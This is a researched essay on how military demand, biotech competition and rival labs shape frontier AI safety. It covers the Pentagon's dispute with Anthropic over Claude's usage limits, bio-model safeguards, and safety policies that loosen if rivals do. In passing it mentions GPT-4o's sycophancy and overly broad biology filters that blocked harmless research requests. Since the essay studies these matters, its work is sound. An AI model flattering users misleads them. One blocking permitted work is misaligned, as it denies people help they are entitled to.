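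The two races are closest in cyber operations, because models tend to get better at finding software flaws as their general ability improves. A frontier lab can therefore create a better hacking tool without setting out to build a weapon. Anthropic briefed senior US officials on Mythos before releasing the model to selected organizations. The National Security Agency, which conducts electronic espionage, soon began using it, according to news reports.

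Hegseth also wants the military to have new models within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying them. A lab that falls behind the frontier may therefore lose military sales, which slightly increases the reward for staying at the frontier. But the 30 days start at public release, so the deadline gives a lab no reason to shorten its own tests before then. It puts more pressure on the Pentagon's tests, which come afterwards.

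### Hegseth's instruction and the rules on autonomous weapons

In a passage headed "Speed Wins", Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means that an AI system does what its developers or users intend. Hegseth did not define the term or estimate either risk.

The comparison could be right for some uses and wrong for others. Suppose a month's delay for testing loses an army 10 units of advantage, whatever the tool, and skipping the tests leaves a 1 percent chance of a serious fault. If the tool schedules truck repairs and a fault would do 100 units of damage on the same scale, the expected damage is 1 and the army should go ahead without the tests. If the tool is a weapon that might fire on civilians or friendly troops, a fault might do 5,000 units of damage, so the expected damage is 50 and the army should wait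 for the tests.

Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove and created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech quoted by Air University, the US Air Force's education center, he said the department now treated barriers in testing as "operational risks". These statements encourage safety shortcuts in military AI, though they don't show that anyone skipped a test. They concern how the Pentagon uses AI, not how labs develop frontier models.

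The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in Pentagon Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires that they allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that they pass realistic tests. Senior officials must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before troops receive them, although the deputy secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent.

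Hegseth's memo does not mention the directive. But the directive is department policy and not a statute, so the new board could in principle waive parts of it. Hegseth also ordered officials to bring existing AI policy into line with the memo.

### The dispute over Claude

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms let them use it for work such as analyzing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. This account comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S.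 District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. Anthropic also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing laws did not anticipate, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons, so a promise to permit every lawful use would have covered weapons that Anthropic thought Claude was not ready for.

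Pentagon officials argued that a private supplier should not be able to veto lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. He said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the department call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits.

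The court record supports the concern about a veto better than the concern about sabotage. Once the Pentagon has deployed a model, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down, or see what users ask it, and has no technical means of enforcing its usage terms. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, so the department could have had the terms it wanted without punishing Anthropic.

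On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said the Pentagon would otherwise declare the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created with sabotage by hostile actors in mind. He also said the department might invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

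### What rival companies accepted

Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department's other suppliers had never raised such concerns. According to *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026), OpenAI had spent months considering whether its employees would accept the "all lawful uses" demand before it offered ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI service for its staff. OpenAI announced its own deal hours after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

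OpenAI says its contract has better safeguards than Anthropic's original one: its models run only in data centers and not aboard weapons, its own safety systems stay in place, and employees with security clearances remain involved. OpenAI also asked the government to offer the same terms to every lab. If the contract works as OpenAI describes, these technical limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's written promises. Some former officials doubted that description. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that one limit OpenAI had described was probably not in the contract. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

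Less is known about Google's and xAI's contracts. Both companies signed prototype agreements in 2025, and the Pentagon planned to use xAI's Grok on classified and unclassified networks, as Annett and Giordano describe. When Biddle wrote in September 2026, the government had released one contract covering OpenAI's work on classified networks but not the other companies' equivalents. Hegseth's remark alone does not show that Google and xAI agreed to allow every lawful use of their models.

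### The court cases

Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company challenged the decisions in two courts on March 9. The cases have had opposite results.

| Date in 2026 | District court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Judge Lin temporarily blocks the government's measures | |
| April 8 | | The court refuses to suspend the label, citing the war with Iran |
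| August 27 | Lin rules that the government unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public statements | |
| September 25 | | Judges uphold the label by two votes to one |
| October 13 | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

Lin struck down Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors, and the label under one law, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the label under the other. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the retaliation claim and accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and make a military operation fail. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the majority's conclusion that Hegseth had stayed within legal and constitutional limits.

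Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even those who have shown no hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The full court had not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably do so (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

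The Pentagon has been replacing Claude. In September, Michael said that about 90 percent of its classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### What the pressure was aimed at

The Pentagon's demand was about usage terms, which Anthropic could have dropped without retraining Claude or changing the public version. The military already had its own version, Claude Gov, which refused fewer requests. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tried the commercial model in 2025, the model refused some of the agency's requests, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

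There is also some evidence of pressure on how models are trained. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for a special version of its technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the phrase came from a Pentagon draft and that it rejected the wording. According to *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), a government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. It is fairly clear that the Pentagon wanted such a model, but whether OpenAI ever agreed to supply one is disputed.

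Hegseth's memo could affect training more broadly. It bars models with "ideological 'tuning'" that makes their answers less truthful and orders officials to create objectivity tests to use when buying models. These tests might reward honesty, which is part of safety, or, if they are poorly designed, agreement with the administration. If labs trained their main models to pass, instead of making separate versions, the tests would affect everyone who uses those models.

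The dispute most threatened Anthropic's ability to compete with its rivals. When it refused the terms, Anthropic could have expected to lose a contract worth at most $200 million. It told the court that the label and the related bans could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, at least ten times as much. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Lin's rulings have limited the damage, but the D.C. Circuit's decision still matters to contractors. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

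Punishment on this scale can change a company's safety incentive. Suppose an AI company expects a limit on military use to save it $250 million in lawsuits and lost trust. It will keep the limit if it would lose only a $200 million contract, but drop it if the government also threatens $2 billion in other sales. Anthropic kept its limits anyway. It may have valued them for their own sake, expected to win in court, or thought other customers would reward it.

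### Maven and the school in Minab

People often cite Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software from Palantir, as an example of the dangers of haste in military AI. The war with Iran began on February 28, 2026, the day after Trump's order against Anthropic. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. A strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab killed about 120 children.

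A thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds, but each strike could have taken longer to approve because many people may have worked at once and planners may have chosen some targets before the war. To judge whether Maven led to less careful decisions, investigators would need to know how long people spent checking each target and how often they made mistakes with and without the software. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports the military's statement that humans make the final decisions, which leaves open how much time or information those humans had.

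The cause of the Minab strike is disputed. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). An old record of what the building contained could have misled human planners without any AI. If Maven repeated the old record and people trusted it because it came from a computer, both the data and the reliance on AI would be to blame. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

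Claude's role in the strike, if any, is unknown. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, but a targeting system can use a language model to summarize reports without using it to pick a building. Amodei said in June that he did not know whether Claude had played any part, according to The Next Web. This is consistent with Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's requests to Claude.

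Even if investigators found that AI had caused the deaths, that would show a failure in how an army used a model. It would not be evidence that any lab had trained or tested its next frontier model less carefully because of the war.

### When armies want safer AI

Soldiers need equipment that works, so military demand can also strengthen a developer's safety incentive. A model that invents an enemy position or stops working in battle can get the people using it killed. Before the Pentagon approves a new version of Claude, it tests the model, as do the companies that host it. According to Judge Lin's order, they give the model realistic requests and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, so it has less opportunity to overlook faults in its own product.

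The military also demands security. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it could support top secret work. If a lab protects its frontier models to the same standard, foreign spies will find them harder to steal. But a clearance for government work may not cover the computers the lab uses to train its next model.

Security rules also slow the military down. One official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official could not build agents in GenAI.mil or connect it to email. These restrictions also limit the damage a faulty agent could do, and they are the kind of barrier Hegseth wants to remove.

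The 2025 contracts also call for the labs to predict risks from their upcoming models and share those predictions with the Pentagon, which could alert officials to dangers early. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that the labs' claimed ability to forecast such risks was dubious.

Secrecy makes military AI hard for outsiders to check. Biddle's information came from more than 400 pages of heavily redacted documents, which the government released only after a lawsuit. Constantin (2026) notes in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that the European Union's AI Act excludes defense. Developers may also learn less from military users. Ordinary users helped OpenAI notice GPT-4o's flattery, but Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's requests to Claude, or even the risk scores that Claude Gov records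 for them, so it depends on the Pentagon to report faults.

### Whether either effect reaches the frontier

Military pressure to refuse less has probably had little effect on public versions of the same model so far, because the labs can make separate military versions and keep them out of later training. Improvements can also stay in the military version. If a Pentagon tester finds that Claude Gov misreads maps, the public version becomes safer only if Anthropic learns of the fault and corrects it there too, which military secrecy makes less likely.

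The connection through shared rivals is stronger, because the same four companies that compete for military contracts also compete at or near the frontier. When a rival will accept looser terms, the Pentagon can refuse a careful company's limits and still get a frontier model. Michael wants several suppliers so that the armed forces never depend on one model that might fall behind. That is sensible for the military, but it makes each supplier easier to replace. If all four companies insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would have to accept those limits, force a company to drop them, or do without the best models.

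OpenAI's request for equal terms might have helped the companies maintain a common position, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Contact between rivals in the military market can therefore support safety as well as weaken it. The public evidence so far concerns terms of use and does not show that a lab shortened its testing of frontier models because a competitor had won a military contract.

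The dispute could also make companies less willing to discuss their models' faults openly. Anthropic had said publicly that Claude was not ready for autonomous weapons, and Lin found that the government punished it for such statements. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the court that the punishment risked discouraging professional debate about dangerous uses. Showing that this has happened would require evidence that companies withheld warnings. If companies do say less, rivals and regulators will learn less about faults that frontier models may share.

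## Biotechnology

Biologists competed long before they had AI. Three of their races are relevant here: to publish a discovery first, to bring an AI-designed drug to market, and to build AI models that specialize in proteins, genes and other biological molecules. Competitors in each race have different goals, and different obstacles can keep a shortcut from causing harm.

### The race to publish

Scientists who publish first get most of the credit, which helps them win grants and promotions. If they hurry and make mistakes, the mistakes usually hurt other scientists, who waste time on a faulty result or have to repeat the work.

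Hill and Stein measured this among structural biologists in *Race to the Bottom* (Quarterly Journal of Economics, 2025). These scientists work out the shape of a protein by growing crystals of it, exposing them to X-rays and fitting a three-dimensional model to the resulting data. Spending more time usually produces better crystals and a better model. Journals require scientists to put their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores every structure by the same technical standards. Few other fields have an objective measure of how carefully scientists work, so protein structures make a good natural test.

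Hill and Stein studied 20,434 structures, each the first of its protein. They built one index of quality from three of the archive's scores, which measure how detailed the X-ray data were, how well the model fitted data that the scientists had set aside, and how many parts of the protein had unrealistic angles. They also measured how long the scientists took to submit each structure after collecting the X-ray data.

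They estimated how promising each protein looked beforehand, because they could not observe how much competition a team expected. They used facts such as the protein's type, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it to predict how often other scientists would cite its structure in the next three years. The prediction explained only about 18 percent of the variation in citations, but promising proteins attracted more competition. A protein at the 90th percentile of predicted citations had about a 10 percent chance of a late-stage race, in which a second team had already submitted its version when the first team's became public. The chance was about 6 percent for a protein at the 10th percentile.

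Scientists finished the promising structures about two and a half months sooner, and these structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure to about the 24th percentile.

Promising proteins might be harder to work on. Adjusting for protein size reduced the difference in quality by only about a tenth, but size is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore compared structural genomics groups, whose mission is to cover as many proteins as possible, with other scientists. These groups published papers on only about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four fifths for other scientists, so they had less reason to fear losing a race. Their promising structures were also worse than their unpromising ones, but only by about 0.26 standard deviations, and the groups spent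 longer on the promising ones. Hill and Stein attribute the rest of the difference among other scientists to competition, which they estimate lowers quality by about 0.4 standard deviations and shortens the work by about four months. They consider the estimate conservative because the structural genomics groups may also care somewhat about being first.

A survey experiment supports this explanation. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly varied the stated chance that a rival was working on the same thing. Scientists told that a rival was almost certain expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told there was almost no chance of one. The scientists who expected a rival also scored 3.4 percent lower on planned checks, though scientists may be reluctant to admit that they would skip any. Scientists in most of the other fields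 surveyed gave similar answers, but only about 8 percent of those contacted across all fields completed the survey.

Later work recovered about three quarters of the lost quality, but the first improvement took an average of 3.1 years. Improving a structure was also expensive, because it usually requires a new experiment. At $80,000 to $160,000 per repeated structure, Hill and Stein estimated that racing had cost the field between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The top of that range counts every repeated structure, although most were no better than the original. Counting only repeats that improved quality gives a range of about $1.5 billion to $3.3 billion.

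Hill and Stein measured the quality of protein structures and did not record accidents or missing precautions. A poor structure does not directly injure anyone, but hurried work may delay some medicines because drug developers less often target proteins whose structures fall below certain standards. The results show that scientists take less care when they fear a rival and other people bear much of the harm. A frontier lab that skips a safety test may also do serious damage to itself, so it could respond to competition differently.

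The study also provides some evidence against shortcuts becoming a habit. The same lead scientists produced worse structures for promising proteins than for their other proteins. On the least promising proteins, scientists outside the structural genomics groups did about as well as those groups, but they should have done worse if hurrying had become a habit. This evidence covers only spillover between projects in the same field.

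Structural biologists once informally limited these races. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, other teams usually left that protein alone. The custom broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved structures remained. Some journals have since tried to reduce the advantage of publishing first by promising to treat a paper the same even if a rival has just published a similar one.

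### The race to sell a drug

Companies that design drugs with AI include Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, and Boltz, which trains models on data from Pfizer. Frontier labs have joined them. Anthropic bought the drug discovery startup Coefficient Bio, and OpenAI has partnerships with Ginkgo Bioworks and Retro Biosciences, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026). In China, Shanghai's Zhangjiang science hub combines molecular design, laboratory work and animal studies in one place.

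Patients have much better protection from shortcuts in this race than chatbot users do. Before a company can sell a new drug, it normally has to test it in animals and then in people, and persuade a regulator that it is safe and works. If the drug unit at Larkfield, the imaginary AI company, skips a computer test for toxicity, the drug will probably fail in animals or in an early trial. Larkfield would then lose money and perhaps its lead, so it has a good reason to run the test. Volunteers in the first human trials face the most danger if it doesn't.

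Trials also limit how much time AI can save. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 made parts of the company's drug design work about ten times faster. But Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says that many ways to speed up drug development depend on policy and operations rather than better science. If Larkfield needs two years to design a drug and eight years to test it and get approval, designing it ten times faster shortens the total only from 10 years to 8.2.

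To save much more time, Larkfield would have to hurry the trials themselves, which are supposed to catch other people's mistakes. Hill and Stein mention AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine trial, in which some volunteers accidentally received half a dose. They think extreme time pressure probably caused the error, which made scientists less confident in the results.

### The race to build biological models

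A specialized biological model might predict a protein's shape or propose a new gene sequence. Universities build most of these models, but companies are more prominent among the best-known ones, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*. Academics compete for citations, and companies for customers and drug discoveries. This competition takes few chips from frontier AI development because even the largest biological training runs use about a hundredth of the computing power of frontier runs. Epoch AI believes a shortage of good data limits these models more than a shortage of computing power does.

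The survey covers 1,196 models, most of them specialized and most released since September 2024. Only 3.2 percent have any documented safeguard, such as a filter on harmful answers, limits on who can use the model, or training data without dangerous sequences. The share is 95 percent among frontier language models and 1.4 percent among the rest. Developers documented a risk assessment before release for only 2.5 percent of the models.

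The share of dangerous biological models with safeguards could be well above 1.4 percent. Epoch AI used language models to extract the information from papers, and its researchers checked by hand only the 72 models they considered notable and any others that seemed to have safeguards. They may have missed safeguards on less prominent models. Many biological models may also be harmless enough to need no safeguard.

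The survey also can't show that racing is why so few models have safeguards. A university team gets citations for publishing its model, while other people would bear the harm from any misuse, so the team would have little reason to spend months on safeguards even if no other team were working on a similar model.

Some developers added protections anyway. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization, left certain viral sequences out of the training data for Evo 2, a DNA model with 40 billion parameters. The openly released version of another model, ESM3, has similar gaps. For the sake of safety, the developers probably made their models less useful to scientists who study those viruses.

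It is unclear how much safety developers gained by leaving viral data out of training. Epoch AI points out that once a model is released for download, others can train it further on the missing data. Models may also learn about one organism from data on its distant relatives, in which case restricting viral data alone may achieve little, according to *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*.

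Turning a computer design into a biological weapon also requires obtaining the DNA and doing difficult laboratory work. American companies that make custom DNA screen orders voluntarily, and a Senate bill introduced in February 2026 would make screening mandatory. Analysts cited by NTI warn that screening orders for resemblance to known threats may not be enough once AI can design new sequences.

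Frontier models make specialized ones easier to use. A scientist can ask an AI agent to find a biological design tool, run it and fix errors in the code. GPT-Rosalind, a biology model that OpenAI released in April 2026, comes with software that connects to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, is about the risks of this combination. If a university publishes a dangerous model without safeguards, a frontier model that can operate it becomes more dangerous, even if the frontier lab changes nothing.

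### How biological risk changed frontier models

Fear of biological weapons has made frontier labs more careful. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. It added filters for a narrow set of dangerous requests and made the model harder to steal for any purpose. According to NTI, several leading labs have concluded that, without safeguards, their models might help a novice make biological weapons, and have added safety systems.

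In June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. The public version, Fable 5, passed most requests about biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went only to selected organizations, at first for cybersecurity. Anthropic said its narrow filters might no longer be enough, because well-funded groups might seek help with dangerous research and the models had become better at real scientific work. In a test related to gene therapy, the models outperformed others built specifically for proteins.

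Anthropic also wrote that it wanted to release Fable safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". With more time, it might have built a filter that could distinguish a cancer researcher from a terrorist. Instead, it released the model sooner with a filter that blocked both, which made Fable less useful to customers. A lab that had not committed to meeting a safety standard before release could have saved the same time by keeping the old, narrow filter.

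These protections are a response to biological danger, not to competition in biotechnology. Competing for scientists and drug companies as customers gives a lab a reason to loosen them, because those customers want fewer blocked requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of its safeguards.

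Other developers' models also limit what one lab's safeguards can achieve. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the most cautious model refused almost all dangerous questions, while the best openly downloadable one refused less than half. The open models were about four months behind the closed ones in ability. Someone Fable refuses to help may therefore have to wait only a few months for an open model as capable as Fable is now. Governments can still use the delay to improve defenses such as DNA screening.

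### A trial with novices

The danger that prompted these protections is hard to measure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that represent skills needed to produce a virus. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters turned off.

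Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and got further through most of the steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

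The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group to finish, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which might be the hardest parts for a real attacker.

The trial included Claude Opus 4, the model that led Anthropic to tighten its protections in May 2025. The help it gave novices now seems to have been modest. But Anthropic acted because it could not rule out a serious danger, and the trial does not rule one out either, since its results are consistent with a 2.6-fold improvement.

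The result is also a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that nearly half of the proteins Mythos 5.1 designed across 12 targets worked as intended, compared with a typical 10 to 15 percent. Novices may still be unable to carry out the experiments, since the trial found that laboratory work was difficult even with good advice. But AI is beginning to do some of that work. In a collaboration between OpenAI and Ginkgo, GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments in an automated laboratory, though experts interviewed by NTI said that such laboratories could still handle only specific procedures. A new trial would have to use current models, include people with some training and provide access to automated equipment.

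### Trusted access for researchers

Anthropic has since relaxed its biology safeguards in two ways. In August 2026 it retrained the filter to allow more harmless requests, and said in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it had checked that the new version still generally caught dangerous research. The filter now interrupts 85 percent fewer harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, while research questions still go to a weaker model. If the filter catches as many dangerous requests as before, the change helps users without reducing safety.

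The other change is a program that gives approved life scientists access to Mythos with fewer restrictions on biology. Anthropic developed it with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September. Whether such a program weakens safety depends on what the lab would otherwise do. Suppose one in a million people who want Larkfield's model for biology intends to build a weapon. If Larkfield removes its filters for a million users, it can expect to help one such person. If it instead approves 10,000 scientists, and its checks catch nine out of ten dangerous applicants, the expected number falls to 0.001. Even if a trained scientist with bad intentions is 50 times as dangerous as an ordinary user, the program carries a twentieth of the risk of opening the model to everyone, though it is still riskier than giving nobody access.

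The factor of 50 matters because experts may gain more from AI than novices do. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can spot wrong answers and ask better questions, which novices often can't do. Checking an applicant's employer reveals little about their intentions, and an outsider might steal an approved account. According to NTI, unauthorized people reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, within days of its announcement.

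Blocking every scientist also has risks. A vaccine researcher who cannot use Mythos may turn to an open model with weaker safeguards, and complaints from customers may lead a lab to loosen its filters for everyone. When Mythos 5.1 came out, it was available only to a set of American organizations, so scientists elsewhere had more reason to look for an alternative.

Competition could also affect how carefully labs vet customers. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind through a trusted access program whose early partners include Amgen and Moderna. If Larkfield takes a month to check a drug company's staff and a rival takes a day, Larkfield may lose the customer. It could respond by checking less, a safety shortcut that would expose its most capable model to less thoroughly vetted users. A common vetting standard, set by the government or agreed by the labs, would remove that incentive.

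## What frontier labs do when rivals move

A frontier lab may decide how much care to take in response to other frontier labs, its customers or its own view of the danger. Users' approval made GPT-4o more sycophantic, and the Pentagon punished Anthropic for limiting military use of Claude. Both pressures came from how the models were applied, but the labs' written safety policies tie safeguards to what rival frontier labs do.

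### What the safety policies allow

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets its rules for releasing dangerous models. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. A model that could significantly increase one of these dangers counts as High and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that could create a new kind of threat counts as Critical and needs them during development too. But if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires.

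To change its safeguards in response to a rival, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

Suppose 100 people want help with a cyberattack, and 90 of them can get it from a rival's unguarded model. OpenAI's safeguards can stop at most the other ten, so OpenAI could argue that loosening them adds little danger. Once it does, the rival can use the same argument against adding any safeguards, because attackers could turn to OpenAI. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival does little to prevent this if the rival has no safeguards.

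Under another passage, which has no such conditions, the committee of OpenAI leaders that judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient also considers the risk that other companies' models already create. A careless rival could therefore make a release easier to approve without OpenAI announcing anything.

OpenAI has announced no adjustment under the clause. When its Astra model approached the Critical level for cyberattacks in 2026, OpenAI would have had little basis for one because Anthropic had restricted Mythos, its strongest hacking model. On September 1, OpenAI rated Astra Critical and described stronger safeguards for it in *Path to Astra*. It was still using its 2025 framework, although *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in August that a new version was on the way.

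Anthropic's original 2023 policy was stricter. The company promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI. Even then, Anthropic warned that it might change its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

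In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. The company also cited greater competition and the lack of regulation, according to Firstpost.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". So it loosened its policy because of what it expected rivals to do, before anyone knew whether they would exploit a pause.

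Anthropic's new policy contains three promises that depend on competitors. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic defines these as models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or models that come with a doubling in the pace of AI progress plausibly caused by automated research.

| What Anthropic finds | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead |
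| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

If even one close competitor is careless, neither promise to delay applies. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider a pause in other circumstances, but it does not commit to one.

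Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. In April it clarified that it might pause even when none of the promises required it, and let the trust that elects most of its board demand outside reviews of its risk reports. In May it revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. In July it specified that a large contribution from AI would not count as a "dramatic acceleration" if overall progress was steady or slowing. Anthropic's explanations for these revisions do not mention competitors. In a securities filing on November 10, it said that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

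The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* warned that the company's adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

None of these clauses lists customer demand as a reason to weaken a safeguard. But a company that weakened one to please customers would be unlikely to say so in its policy, so this is only weak evidence that customer demand doesn't affect safeguards.

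Rivals also copy each other's precautions. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, and GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on models' capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". He writes that he encourages it by asking people who join Anthropic because of one of its practices to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few have done this, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

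### Shorter tests and late reports

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time its staff and outside testers had to examine new models from months to days. Testers had six months for GPT-4, but some had less than a week for the later o3. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to keep up with competitors. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), a press report from the same month, also attributes OpenAI's clause on rivals to commercial pressure to release models quickly.

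In its framework, OpenAI gives a technical reason for relying more on automated tests, which it supplements with occasional deeper studies. Advances in reasoning let it improve models without as much new training, so it releases them more often and needs tests that can keep up. That may be true, but OpenAI could also have released fewer models and tested each for longer.

How long a test takes is a poor measure of how careful it is. If a computer can run a set of questions in an afternoon that once took a team a month, finishing early does no harm. But some faults take longer to find. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities showed up only after two months. Testing less often can also be more careful. In 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between its full assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had led staff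 to favor frequent tests over thorough ones.

The labs have also published some safety reports late and skipped others. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later. Google said the first release had been experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report and said it was not a frontier model. When a report is late, people start using the model before outsiders can check the test results, though the company may still have tested the model before release.

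Eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic relaxed the model's security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that too few employees could carry out such a theft to affect the risk significantly. The timing suggests that the release influenced the decision, but it doesn't show that competition did, because Anthropic would have faced the same deadline if it had set the date without a rival in mind.

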